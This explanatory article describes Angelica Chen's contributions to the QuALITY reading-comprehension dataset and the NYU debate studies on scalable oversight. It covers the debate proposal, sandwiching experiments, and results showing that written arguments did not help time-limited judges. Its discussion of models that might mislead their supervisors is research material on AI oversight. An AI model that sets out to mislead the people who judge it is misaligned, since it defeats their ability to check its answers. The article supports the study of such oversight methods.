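# Angelica Chen's part in QuALITY and the NYU single-turn debate study

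## What were the two projects, and what did Angelica Chen do in them?

Angelica Chen is a machine-learning researcher who, as a doctoral student at New York University (NYU), coauthored two 2022 papers that became reference points for research on how people might supervise AI systems. The first introduced QuALITY, a dataset of 6,737 four-option questions about English texts that average about 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model takes as input). Pang, Parrish and colleagues presented *QuALITY* (2022) in Seattle in July at NAACL, the conference of the North American chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). On half of the questions, most annotators chose a wrong answer when they had only 45 seconds. The best language model in the paper scored 55.4% on the whole set, against 93.5% for people who could read the full text.

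The second paper, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), used a draft of that dataset to test debate, a proposed method of supervision in which two debaters argue for competing answers and a less informed judge picks one. Short quotations from the text made judges with a 90-second limit more accurate, but short written arguments for a right and a wrong answer did not. The paper reported this result on 26 May 2022 at the first Workshop on Learning with Natural Language Supervision, held with the ACL's annual meeting in Dublin.

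The documents describe Chen's work only on QuALITY, and the work they describe is mostly technical.

### The problem of scalable oversight

Developers steer language models largely by having people label or rank outputs, then training the model to produce more of what those people approved. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the human supervisor cannot readily check. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) called for supervision that keeps working after models reach broadly human-level performance, including when a model has information its supervisors lack or is trying to mislead them.

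The problem can arise even if a model does not intend to deceive. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, pointed out that a system that learns from human answers may have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best. If a plausible error earns the same approval as a correct answer, training does not favor the correct one. Samuel Bowman, the NYU professor who advised the QuALITY project and is the last author of both papers, later described the aim in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023). He was looking for a way to get reliable answers from language models to factual questions that no human could otherwise answer.

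### The debate proposal

Debate is one candidate solution. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) arrived at it in *AI safety via debate* by considering progressively harder tasks. For some tasks, a person can show the system what to do. For others, such as making a robot do a backflip, the person cannot demonstrate the task but can recognise success. For still harder tasks, the person cannot reliably recognise success either, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to find. A second system could point out the flaw, but the person may be unable to tell whether it is real, so the criticism also needs a critic. Debate lets this exchange continue until it reaches a point that the person can decide.

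In the simplest version of debate, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge, who can be a person or a model, reads the exchange, decides which answer is correct, and declares that debater the winner. The judge may be instructed, for example, to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so each debater trains to maximise its own chance of winning.

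Irving and colleagues gave the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first has no further answer, Bali wins. A complete comparison of the two places would be a vast tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows only one path through it. When both debaters are strong, each steers towards the opponent's weakest point, so the outcome of that path is evidence about the rest of the tree.

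There is a mathematical version of this argument, in which an algorithm *H* replaces the human judge. *H* runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. On its own, *H* can settle the class of problems known as P. If one system may supply a supporting statement *x* for *H* to check, the reachable class becomes NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to verify. With an opponent who may reply *y*, the first debater wins only if some *x* survives every possible reply:

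∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Each further turn adds another quantifier. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question *q*, optimal play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains NP, and researchers generally believe it is much larger.

Counting primes helps show how such a weak judge can do this. Suppose a debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below some enormous number and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false. Her opponent, Bob, names that half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check some addition and subtraction along the way, then test whether that number is prime. Even though the range is exponentially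 large, Bob can find the error in a modest number of steps.

Outside mathematics, the scheme depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They wrote that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. They hoped that, if it holds, both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible in equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

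### Why the proposal needs human judges

The theorem assumes a judge that performs its checks without error, but people make mistakes. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. A judge might also fail to follow the debate. Or, if one side makes a moving argument and a weak one, the judge might keep believing the moving one even after the opponent has shown that the weak one is misleading.

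Irving and Askell thought debate might amplify a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. It could help a careful judge follow reasoning that he or she would never have produced alone, but it might also reward debaters for exploiting a judge's confirmation bias, leaving that judge worse off than before. They suggested, only as an intuition, that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and fails below it. Research on AI alone cannot show whether ordinary people are above that threshold.

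The first experiment in the 2018 paper did not address this, since it involved no people. The judge was a neural network that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two players, run by a search algorithm, could see the whole image. One committed to the true label and the other to a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% of the time when they were chosen through debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The players could select misleading pixels but could not lie about them, so they had far fewer ways to be dishonest than language allows. Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. They found lying extremely difficult in informal play but ran no formal study.

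Debate was hard to test in natural language in 2018 because language models were too weak to argue well. Irving and Askell proposed having people play the debaters instead, but human debaters are no cleverer than human judges. To make up for this, the 2018 paper had already suggested giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, so that their extra knowledge stands in for better reasoning. It also recommended assigning one side to be honest and the other to lie, because people, unlike a trained system, may be inclined to tell the truth.

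The NYU debate study comes close to this recipe. Its writers had read a whole story and argued for assigned answers, while its judges had too little time to read it. How much we can learn from such results about supervising very capable systems depends partly on whether a gap in reading time is a fair stand-in for a gap in intelligence.

Sandwiching is a related, more general form of such experiments. It tests oversight with non-experts as supervisors, on tasks where experts can later check the result. The name refers to the model's position between the two groups, since it is more capable at the task than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. Bowman and colleagues, who took the idea from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, illustrated it with medical advice. People without medical training would try to get a language model to give only sound advice, without consulting a clinician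 or the medical literature. Once they were satisfied, clinicians would evaluate the result. Everyone may be in the non-experts' position with future systems, but in these experiments experts can still find out whether the non-experts were fooled.

QuALITY suits the same arrangement because readers who have finished the text can settle the answer, while readers in a hurry often cannot. The 2022 debate study had a similar split between its human participants, but people wrote the arguments, so there was no model in the middle. Debate was still largely untried, and Bowman and colleagues wrote in November 2022 that nobody had yet shown that it or the other sophisticated proposals worked in practice.

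### What the record credits to Chen

Chen is the sixth of QuALITY's eleven authors. Asterisks mark Richard Yuanzhe Pang, Alicia Parrish and Nitish Joshi as equal lead contributors. At the end of the paper, Pang and colleagues divide the work into twelve tasks and give the initials of the people responsible for each. Chen's initials appear under four tasks, shown in the first four rows below. The other three rows show the tasks that matter most for deciding whose ideas and conclusions the paper contains.

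| Task | People credited |
|---|---|
| Data-collection backend infrastructure | Chen |
| Modeling | Phang, Chen |
| Preprocessing passages | Chen, Nangia, Joshi, Phang |
| Locating passage sources | Parrish, Ma, Padmakumar, Chen, Nangia, Joshi, Thompson |
| Data-collection protocol design | Nangia, Parrish, Pang, Bowman, He |
| Data analysis | Parrish, Joshi, Pang, Padmakumar |
| Writing | Parrish, Pang, Nangia, Joshi, Phang, He, Bowman |

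The backend is the only task Chen carried out alone. A backend is usually the software behind the pages users see, which stores material, assigns tasks and records responses. Pang and Jana Thompson built the interface itself. The contribution statement does not describe the backend further, but the backend was a substantial part of a project that collected questions from 22 writers over several rounds and had 45 annotators check them, partly under a time limit. Chen shared the "modeling" work with Jason Phang, which covers the experiments that measured how well existing language models could answer the questions.

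The 45-second test, QuALITY's most distinctive feature, is part of the protocol design, and the contribution statement gives no basis for crediting Chen with that, or with the paper's analysis or writing. Contribution lists are coarse and can miss informal input within a team of eleven. But this one is specific enough to support saying that Chen built the data-collection infrastructure and helped test models on QuALITY, though not that Chen designed the dataset.

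Much less is on record about Chen's part in the debate study. Chen is fourth of seven authors, after Parrish, Harsh Trivedi and Ethan Perez, who are marked with asterisks as equal contributors, and before Nikita Nangia, Phang and Bowman. The paper has no statement of who did what, so readers can't tell from it whether Chen worked on the software, the design or something else. Assuming that Chen had the same roles as in QuALITY would be a guess. Parrish and Bowman were the contacts for correspondence. Bowman posted "A Small Negative Result on Debate" on the forum LessWrong on 12 April 2022, according to a listing on GreaterWrong.

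Chen did not take part in the follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), which added a round of counter-arguments and again found no benefit. Perez is not among its seven authors either. Later work often cites the two studies together, most recently *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), which makes it easy to attribute both to the same people.

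### Chen's other research

Debate was a small part of Chen's work. Chen's homepage from about 2024 lists Kyunghyun Cho as doctoral adviser and names two main interests, learning from rich feedback and understanding how language models learn. Before the doctorate, Chen studied computer science at Princeton and worked as a software engineer at Google.

Of Chen's research interests, feedback is the closest to oversight. In standard methods, a person chooses the better of two outputs, and each choice provides very little information. Chen, Jérémy Scheurer, Perez and others trained models on written comments instead. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, notes on its page *Angelica Chen* (undated) that a comment conveys more information per human evaluation than a comparison. An early version of that work appeared at the same Dublin workshop as the debate study. Written comments help when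 the person already knows what is wrong with an output, while debate is meant for cases where the person does not.

Chen also belonged to the NYU group that was building datasets at the time. The dblp page *Angelica Chen* lists BBQ, a benchmark for social bias in question answering on which Chen was second author, and SQuALITY, a collection of summaries of long documents. Later entries cover how abilities emerge during training and whether preference training teaches models to rank outputs as people do. By 2025, they include work on using language models to design biological sequences.

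Angelica Chen appears to have published no individual statement on debate or scalable oversight. The closest is a joint paper from December 2023 on the theory of games with very many possible moves, *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), led by Xinyi Chen of Google DeepMind and Princeton. It describes debate as a way for humans to supervise AI on tasks too complex for them to complete efficiently, and reports the 2022 result in one neutral sentence. Bowman's slides for a talk on scalable oversight, *alignment workshop 2023* (2023), list Angelica Chen among many people who gave "contributions or advice" to the projects in the talk, without specifying which. Neither source shows whether Angelica Chen took the negative result as a reason to doubt debate.

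## How was QuALITY built, and why did oversight researchers use it?

Pang and colleagues built QuALITY to test whether language models could understand long documents. Most of the best models at the time could process only a few hundred words at once, and most reading tests used passages that a person could finish in a few minutes. They hoped a harder test would lead to better systems for tasks such as summarisation and following the news, and did not list supervising AI among their aims.

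The best-known test on longer texts, NarrativeQA, covered whole books and film scripts, but its question writers worked from summaries. More than 60% of its questions were "who" or "what" questions, and fewer than 10% were "why" questions. Many of the books were so famous that a model's training data could have included discussions of them. NarrativeQA also required free-text answers, which are hard to grade fairly. Pang and colleagues therefore chose multiple choice and paid people to read each text in full before writing questions about it.

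### Texts and writers

QuALITY has 381 texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words each. Of these, 285 are stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, mostly science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s. Another 66 are articles from *Slate* magazine, and the other 30 are non-fiction from elsewhere. The team also tried transcribed conversations but dropped them because the writers could not come up with difficult questions about everyday talk.

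The team hired 22 writers from 169 applicants on the freelancing site Upwork, after giving 37 of the applicants a paid trial. Fifteen of the writers had degrees in subjects such as English, philosophy or education, and eleven had taught English or literature. Two writers wrote ten questions each for every text.

A writer earned $12.50 per text, plus $1.20 for every question that careful readers could answer and hurried readers could not. On average, 42% of questions earned the bonus. Between batches, writers learned how their questions had done and which wrong option had tempted readers most. Including questions the team later threw away, the dataset cost $9.10 per question.

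### Separating hard questions from unclear ones

QuALITY's 45-second test adapts an earlier method in which people try to write questions that a current model will answer incorrectly. Models did so badly on long texts that a wrong answer would have revealed little about the question, so Pang and colleagues had the writers try to write questions that people would get wrong under time pressure.

In this test, which the paper calls speed validation, five annotators tried each question. Each annotator read the question and its options without a time limit, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords. The text then disappeared, and the annotator had five seconds to choose an answer. A blank counted as wrong, and each correct answer earned 20 cents. One question in ten was an effort check, designed to be answerable in the time. Annotators got 83.8% of these right, so carelessness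 does not explain their much lower scores on the rest.

Hurried readers can also get a question wrong because it is badly written. To catch such questions, the team had other annotators read the whole text without a time limit, answer the question and say whether it had a single best answer. Three annotators checked each question meant for training models, and five checked each question meant for testing them. According to Pang and colleagues' notes to the dataset, the correct answer is the one with the most votes, including the question writer's. The team kept a question only if more than half of the annotators chose that answer and more than half found the question clear. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 passed. QuALITY-HARD consists of the 3,360 of those that a majority of each question's timed annotators had answered incorrectly.

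One example comes from the slides that Pang and colleagues presented in Seattle. The question asks which option best describes Dr. Lessing's worries about his book. The correct answer is that having to back up his claims could keep him from being objective. One of the distractors is that he cannot see how to publish the facts without some confusing information about a boy. The slides do not give the votes, so suppose they went like this:

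- **With 45 seconds:** two annotators choose the correct answer, two choose the distractor about the boy, and one runs out of time. Only two of five are right.
- **With the whole text:** four of five annotators choose the correct answer, and all five find the question clear. With the writer's vote, the correct answer has five votes out of six.

The question enters the dataset with a HARD label, and the writer receives a $1.20 bonus. If one more person in the timed group had answered correctly, the question would have been in the easier half and the writer would not have received the bonus. If all five people who read the full text had chosen the distractor, it would have become the official answer. The official answer differed from the writer's on about 4% of the questions.

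Annotators who read the full text also estimated how much of it each question required. They judged that only 26.1% of HARD questions needed a third of the text or more, compared with 21.7% of the others. They often disagreed about individual questions, so these figures are rough, but the evidence for most HARD questions seems fairly compact. The difficulty lies in finding and interpreting it within 45 seconds, so a few well-chosen quotations could help a hurried judge a great deal.

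### How people and models scored

Three new annotators answered each of 367 sampled questions with no time limit. The human score of 93.5% is the accuracy of their majority vote. On the HARD questions, that accuracy fell to 89.1%. A majority vote corrects some individual mistakes, so a single reader would probably score a little lower.

DeBERTaV3-large, the best model the team tested, took in only 512 tokens at a time, so a separate program had to pick out about 300 words that looked relevant to the question. The model then scored 55.4% overall and at best 46.7% on HARD, where guessing would give 25%.

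The same model scored 43.3% when it saw the questions and options without any of the text. The excerpts therefore added only 12.1 points, and Pang and colleagues suspected that models used them poorly. The result also implies that the questions and options contain clues. These clues must be fairly subtle, because choosing whichever option shared the most words with the text gave only 26.6%. A judge in an oversight experiment may therefore do better than chance without reading the text, and the experimenters need to measure by how much.

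These model scores are now out of date. In June 2025, Laitenberger, Manning and Liu gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the full texts in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, and it scored 91.2% on the 2,086 questions of the development set, the part reserved for trying out models. In October 2026, Jayraj, Goyal and Goyal tested GPT-4o on a harder task in *Tree Navigation Without LLM Summaries*. They gave it only about 2,000 tokens of each text, and it still scored 86.4% on the same questions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so both figures probably understate what current models can do. The official leaderboard that Pang and colleagues maintain dates from September 2024, and its top score is 83.1%.

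QuALITY has little use left as a test of long-document comprehension, but it still suits oversight research, which benefits from models that understand the story better than the judge does.

### Why it suited oversight experiments

Sandwiching experiments in many subjects require hiring specialists. With QuALITY, almost any fluent reader can become the expert by reading a story for about 25 minutes, and the same reader under a time limit can serve as the non-expert. The distractors are also useful, because a misleading adviser needs a wrong answer that sounds plausible.

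Bowman and colleagues used QuALITY for one of the first sandwiching experiments, which they ran at the AI company Anthropic in 2022. They allowed five minutes per question, too little time to read a story of about 5,000 words. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter language model that had the story in its input. Anthropic had trained the model to be a helpful assistant, but it often made mistakes, so participants had to work out when to believe it.

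Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. The results below cover four of the five participants. In the two group votes, more confident answers counted more.

| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person alone, five minutes | 48.6% |
| Four people voting, five minutes | 50.0% |
| Assistant alone, answering directly | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 66.9% |
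| One person with the assistant, five minutes | 76.8% |
| Four people with the assistant, voting | 86.0% |
| People with no time limit (from the QuALITY paper) | 93.5% |

A person and the assistant together beat either one alone by a wide margin. The participants' notes suggest they managed this by asking the assistant for a quotation that contained the answer, then looking it up in the story. Even when the assistant only paraphrased, it often mentioned a distinctive term such as "radium gun" that they could search for. This worked less well on questions of interpretation, where the assistant tended to invent things. Such questions made up 27.8% of a sample of 500 QuALITY questions that Pang and colleagues classified.

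The assistant also made people more confident, sometimes wrongly. Of the answers in which the group was most confident, 12% were wrong. Bowman and colleagues did not consider the method good enough for high-stakes use. They also noted that they had shown participants the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do when supervising a system on an open question. The assistant made errors but had no incentive to defend them, unlike a debater who must argue for the wrong answer.

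### How well a time limit imitates a gap in ability

Bowman and colleagues left out the fifth participant because this person had scored 89% without help, apparently by reading very fast. The exclusion was reasonable, since the experiment required people who could not do the task alone. It also exposes a weakness in the set-up, because reading quickly can overcome a five-minute limit but not a lack of clinical training.

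While the NYU team was building the dataset, average accuracy in the 45-second test rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, even though the writers were paid throughout to make their questions harder. Pang and colleagues thought the annotators had probably found better ways to search. The team also dropped 11 annotators for low accuracy, mostly in the early rounds, which may account for part of the rise. Some questions labeled HARD early on might have counted as easy by the end. Judges in an oversight experiment could also improve with practice, so experimenters have to separate that improvement from the effect of the method they are testing.

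A more basic objection is that withholding information from people does not make them less able. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call information asymmetry, where the judge is denied the source material, "a poor proxy for capability asymmetry". Someone who has not read a story can often settle a question about it once they see the right page, while someone who knows no physics could see every relevant page of a physics argument and still be unable to judge it. Jiang and colleagues therefore ran their own experiments on expert-level exam questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a related point from Kenton and colleagues (2024), that the information gap in QuALITY experiments limits how fully those experiments can test the advantages theory predicts for debate.

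This objection is a strong reason not to draw conclusions from QuALITY about systems that reason better than people do. It is weaker for the more ordinary problem of an AI system that has read or written far more than its supervisor has time to check, because a time limit models that situation fairly directly.

When the judge is a language model, it may also have trained on the stories it is supposed never to have seen. The Gutenberg stories and QuALITY's questions are freely available online, as are the answers outside the test set. One check is to ask a model the questions without the texts, as *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) does in its closed-book experiments. This check is not conclusive on its own, because a good score could come from clues in the questions and options rather than from memory.

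Finally, QuALITY scores closely track general ability, so a high score is not evidence that a model is safe. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether benchmarks associated with AI safety measure anything other than general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, a weighted combination of its results on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. QuALITY's correlation was 88.8% with the capability score and 91.6% with the amount of computation used in training. By comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

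Ren and colleagues concluded that QuALITY is a capabilities benchmark, and that many oversight methods developed on such datasets are repackaged ways of making models more capable. The first conclusion fits Pang and colleagues' purpose in building the dataset. The second does not follow from the correlations alone, because they describe how well models answer questions by themselves, while an oversight experiment measures how much a method helps a judge. The two are easy to confuse, because if researchers repeated the Anthropic experiment with a stronger assistant, the human team would probably score higher even if people had become no better at catching its mistakes. To attribute the higher score to the oversight method, researchers would have to compare it with other ways of using the same assistant.

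## What did the single-turn debate study test and find?

Parrish and colleagues tested about the simplest form of debate, with one short written argument for each of two answers and no replies. They wanted to know whether people with too little time to read a story would answer questions about it more accurately after seeing both arguments. People wrote the arguments for this first test, but if the method worked, the researchers hoped to train language models to write them and cite their evidence.

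### How the writers argued

The questions came from a draft of QuALITY, but each had two options instead of four, the correct answer and one distractor. A distractor qualified if at least three of the five annotators in the 45-second test had chosen it, or if more than half of the annotators who read the whole text had named it the best of the wrong options. About half of the questions had a distractor that met both criteria. The team discarded questions in which no distractor met either criterion.

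Fourteen writers, hired on Upwork from 112 applicants, wrote the arguments. Each writer read a story and then defended one assigned answer to each question about it. The team did not tell writers which answers were correct, although someone who has just read the story can usually work that out. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long, or roughly 85 words. The writer also had to pick one to three short quotations from the story, called snippets, of up to 250 characters each.

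Writers earned $18 per story, plus a bonus each time a judge in a preliminary group chose the answer they had defended. The bonus was 10 cents if that answer was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because a wrong answer is harder to defend. Before starting the next round, writers could see how many of these judges each argument had persuaded.

The team released 2,944 of the arguments, which cover 112 passages and average 2.4 snippets each. Half defend a correct answer. The release excludes arguments about texts in QuALITY's non-public test set.

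### How the judging worked

The main experiment had 194 judges, all workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each had scored above 90% on a short reading test. Judges could study the question and the two options for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second timer, when the full story appeared. When the time ran out, the story disappeared and they had another 30 seconds to submit an answer. They earned 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents if they were right, and learned immediately whether they were.

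The three conditions differed in what judges saw along with the story. In P (passage only), they saw just the story. In PS (passage and snippets), they also saw the quotations that the two writers had chosen, and could click on each one to find it in the story. In PSA (passage, snippets and arguments), they saw the written arguments as well. Judges rotated through the conditions, but nobody judged the same question twice. About one task in ten was an easy attention check, and the median judge got 88.9% of these right.

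One of the questions is about what showed the humbleness of Si, a space pilot who retires and goes to Manhattan to celebrate in *Spaceman on a Spree*, a 1963 science-fiction story by Mack Reynolds. The correct option is that Si did not realise people at the Kudos Room, a fashionable bar, would consider him a celebrity. The distractor is his "quaint behavior" at a banquet where he received a gold watch.

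The writer defending the correct answer pointed out that Si had dreamed of such a place while alone in his spacecraft, and that he seemed taken aback when a woman called Natalie recognised him. The three quotations supporting this argument all came from the bar scene. The other writer argued that people in Si's profession valued money and prestige, while Si did not care for gold watches and wanted only enough to live on. Three genuine quotations supported that argument too, including one saying that Si "would have preferred something a bit more tangible" than a watch.

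The second argument is selective, as the full story shows. The story is available with QuALITY on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets. The rest of the sentence about something more tangible makes clear that Si had in mind shares to add to his portfolio. The word "quaintness" appears near the banquet, but it describes the watch. At the banquet, Si was "grinning inwardly" because his employers could no longer make him fly. A judge in a hurry could easily miss these details, especially since the watch is in the story's first sentence and the bar comes much later.

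The correct argument also has a weakness. Before going out, Si carefully attached his space pin to his lapel, thinking a bit of prestige would do no harm, and Natalie recognised him by it. An opponent could have used this to question his humbleness. But in a single-turn debate neither writer answers the other, so the judge had to find any such objection without their help.

### Snippets helped, arguments did not

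Judges were most accurate in PS and least accurate in P. Parrish and colleagues show the overall results only in a chart, but an appendix gives exact figures for three groups of questions, sorted by how the distractor had qualified. Guessing between the two options would give 50% accuracy.

| How the distractor qualified | P | PS | PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both criteria (about half of the questions) | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
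| Only the hurried readers' choices | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Only the full readers' choices | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

On the questions whose distractor met both criteria, snippets raised accuracy by 5.3 points, and adding the arguments lowered it by 1.6. The conditions ranked in the same order in the other two groups. The team did not report a significance test for these differences and concluded only that the arguments had no clear effect, so the small drop when the arguments were added is weak evidence that arguments do harm. The judges had room to improve, since people who read the full texts did well on QuALITY's harder, four-option format.

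Comparing PS with PSA isolates the effect of the written arguments. Judges in both conditions had the same story and quotations, but only those in PSA could read the debaters' arguments. The negative result therefore applies to the debaters' explanation and persuasion. The quotations did help. Each debater searched a long story for the lines that best supported one side, and judges who saw both selections did better than judges who had only the story.

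Whether debate "helped" thus depends on the comparison. Judges in PSA, who had everything the format offers, did better than judges in P in all three groups of questions, by between 1.0 and 5.2 points. The paper's title is accurate if debate means the arguments, but less accurate if it means the arguments and evidence together. The study also can't show that rivalry made the snippets useful, because it had no condition in which a neutral reader picked them, and a good search tool might have done as well.

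The length of an argument and its number of snippets did influence judges. For every ten extra words in an argument, judges were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it defended. Each extra snippet added 4.2 points in PSA and 2.8 in PS. These effects are small but statistically significant, and the effect of length is a little worrying because correct and incorrect arguments did not differ significantly in length.

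### Possible reasons for the result

Parrish and colleagues wrote that their result on debate was "not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness of such a set-up". They thought explanations would probably help people in some tasks under some conditions, and they discussed several reasons why the arguments might have failed in this task.

A lack of time does not seem to explain the judges' performance. Some preliminary judges complained that 60 seconds was not enough to read the arguments, so the team also tried limits of 90 and 120 seconds. Accuracy hardly changed, and the small improvement appeared mostly in P, which had no arguments to read. In the main experiment, most judges answered before the timer ran out. The median time was 69 seconds in P, 54 in PS and 57 in PSA, and judges who took longer on average were not more accurate.

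The pilots rule out little beyond the possibility that another half-minute would have made the arguments helpful. Even 120 seconds is a small fraction of the time it takes to read a story, and the team recognised that it might still have been too short. The median times also suggest that judges did not read the arguments closely. Two full-length arguments contain about 170 words, which would take an ordinary reader around 40 seconds, yet the median judge spent only three seconds longer in PSA than in PS. Judges must have skimmed the arguments, skipped them, or read them in place of the snippets and the story. If so, PSA did not test what happens when a judge considers an argument carefully.

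Judges' mistrust of the arguments is another possible explanation. The team surveyed judges who had completed at least ten tasks in every condition, and 91 replied. Of these, 51 said they used the arguments, 21 had ignored them from the start or given up on them after finding them too misleading, and 19 gave answers that fitted neither group. Ignoring the arguments was sensible when one of every pair defended a wrong answer, but debate needs a judge who can learn something from a biased source.

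But mistrust cannot explain much of the result. If the arguments had helped everyone else, a quarter of judges ignoring them would have reduced the average benefit by about a quarter, not eliminated it. Judges who said they read the arguments were not significantly more accurate in PSA than those who said they ignored them, while judges who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who said they did not. These are self-reports from people who chose their own strategies, so they don't establish cause, but they are consistent with the comparison between conditions.

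The most important explanation for the theory is that the debaters never responded to each other's arguments. In Irving and colleagues' proposal, the opponent exposes a lie, but in this study the judge had to find it unaided. Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need several turns to be helpful, and tested this a few months later.

### Adding counter-arguments

For the two-turn study of October 2022, Parrish and colleagues kept the original questions, arguments and snippets and hired writers to produce counter-arguments, each of which responded to one argument and could include new snippets. The team recruited 32 judges on Upwork, kept the 16 who did best in a pilot, and allowed them five minutes per judgment, up from 90 seconds in the earlier study. Five minutes was well above the selected judges' median times in the pilot, which were 73 seconds to weigh the first arguments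 and 117 seconds for a later judgment with the story in front of them.

One question was about the main concern of an alien ship. The correct answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its master, and the distractor was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the distractor argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and it included a line in which the ship explains that its masters wish to "question and examine" the passengers. The counter-argument to the correct side was that its argument was deceptive because it left out the masters' ill intent, and this was supported with lines suggesting that the ship was a trap. The judge therefore saw both a good rebuttal and a misleading one that also cited real evidence.

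Judges answered once after the first arguments and again after the counter-arguments. The study again compared PS with PSA and had no passage-only condition. Judges in PS saw the snippets from each round but none of the prose.

Judges answered on a seven-point slider, with "abstain" in the middle and increasing confidence in one of the two answers towards either end. The team added "abstain" because a wrong answer can be much worse than no answer when the stakes are high. Arguments that did not produce more correct answers might still be valuable if they helped judges recognise when they did not know.

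The payments determined when judges should abstain. At first, abstaining earned 15 cents, while answering at the lowest confidence level earned 30 cents if right and lost 5 cents if wrong. A judge who was 60% sure could expect 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 5 = 16 cents from answering, slightly more than from abstaining. Judges were more confident than the team had expected. Several said they disliked appearing indecisive, or thought the task was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct. The team then changed the payments so that abstaining was the better choice for anyone less than about 75% sure, and told the judges it was far better to abstain than to be wrong.

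These are the judges' final answers, after the counter-arguments. The last column leaves out abstentions and is calculated from the other figures.

| Payment scheme and condition | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, without arguments (PS) | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
| Simple, with arguments (PSA) | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
| Stricter, without arguments (PS) | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
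| Stricter, with arguments (PSA) | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

The stricter payments lowered the share of correct answers both with and without arguments, mainly because judges abstained more often. The team found no significant effect of the arguments on accuracy under either payment scheme. Under the simple scheme, judges did slightly worse with arguments and were more often confidently wrong. Under the stricter scheme, judges who chose to answer were almost equally accurate with and without them.

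Parrish and colleagues nevertheless described debate on such questions as "potentially harmful" when judges have little reason to abstain. The warning is fair, but the experiment did not establish harm. With only 16 judges, it could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

The counter-arguments seem to have had very little effect on judges' accuracy. Under the simple scheme, accuracy in PSA went from 72.8% before judges saw them to 72.2% after. Under the stricter scheme it rose by 4.1 points, but it also rose by 3.4 points in PS, where judges had received only the additional snippets. Bad writing is not an obvious explanation, because members of the team rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments, and the averages were all above 7 out of 10. They also found that 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers, and 85% of those for incorrect ones, clearly responded to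 the argument they were meant to attack.

So the lack of any reply cannot fully explain the single-turn result. Later experiments with other kinds of debaters and tasks support this conclusion. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used trained AI debaters on QuALITY, judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference on code and logic tasks.

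Two turns still fall far short of the extended exchange that Irving and colleagues described. A writer who gives the final counter-argument can mislead the judge without being rebutted. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues made this criticism of both studies in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), and added that the judges could not question the debaters.

The questions may also have been a poor fit for debate. The team examined the arguments and found that for some questions the text plainly supported one answer, which left the other side to quote out of context or lie. Other questions, such as those about a story's mood, called for interpretation, and both answers could be defended to some extent. Parrish and colleagues suspected that these questions made debate especially difficult. The question about Si's humbleness looks like one of them. More turns would have brought out the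 space pin, but a judge would still have had to decide how much it mattered.

Finally, the judges in both studies had access to the story. Michael and colleagues suggested that judges may have learned more from skimming it than from reading the debaters' arguments, and so paid the arguments little attention. The success of the snippets makes this plausible, because clicking on a good quotation takes a judge to the relevant part of the story, where they can often answer the question without an explanation.

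## Does debate help judges in later experiments?

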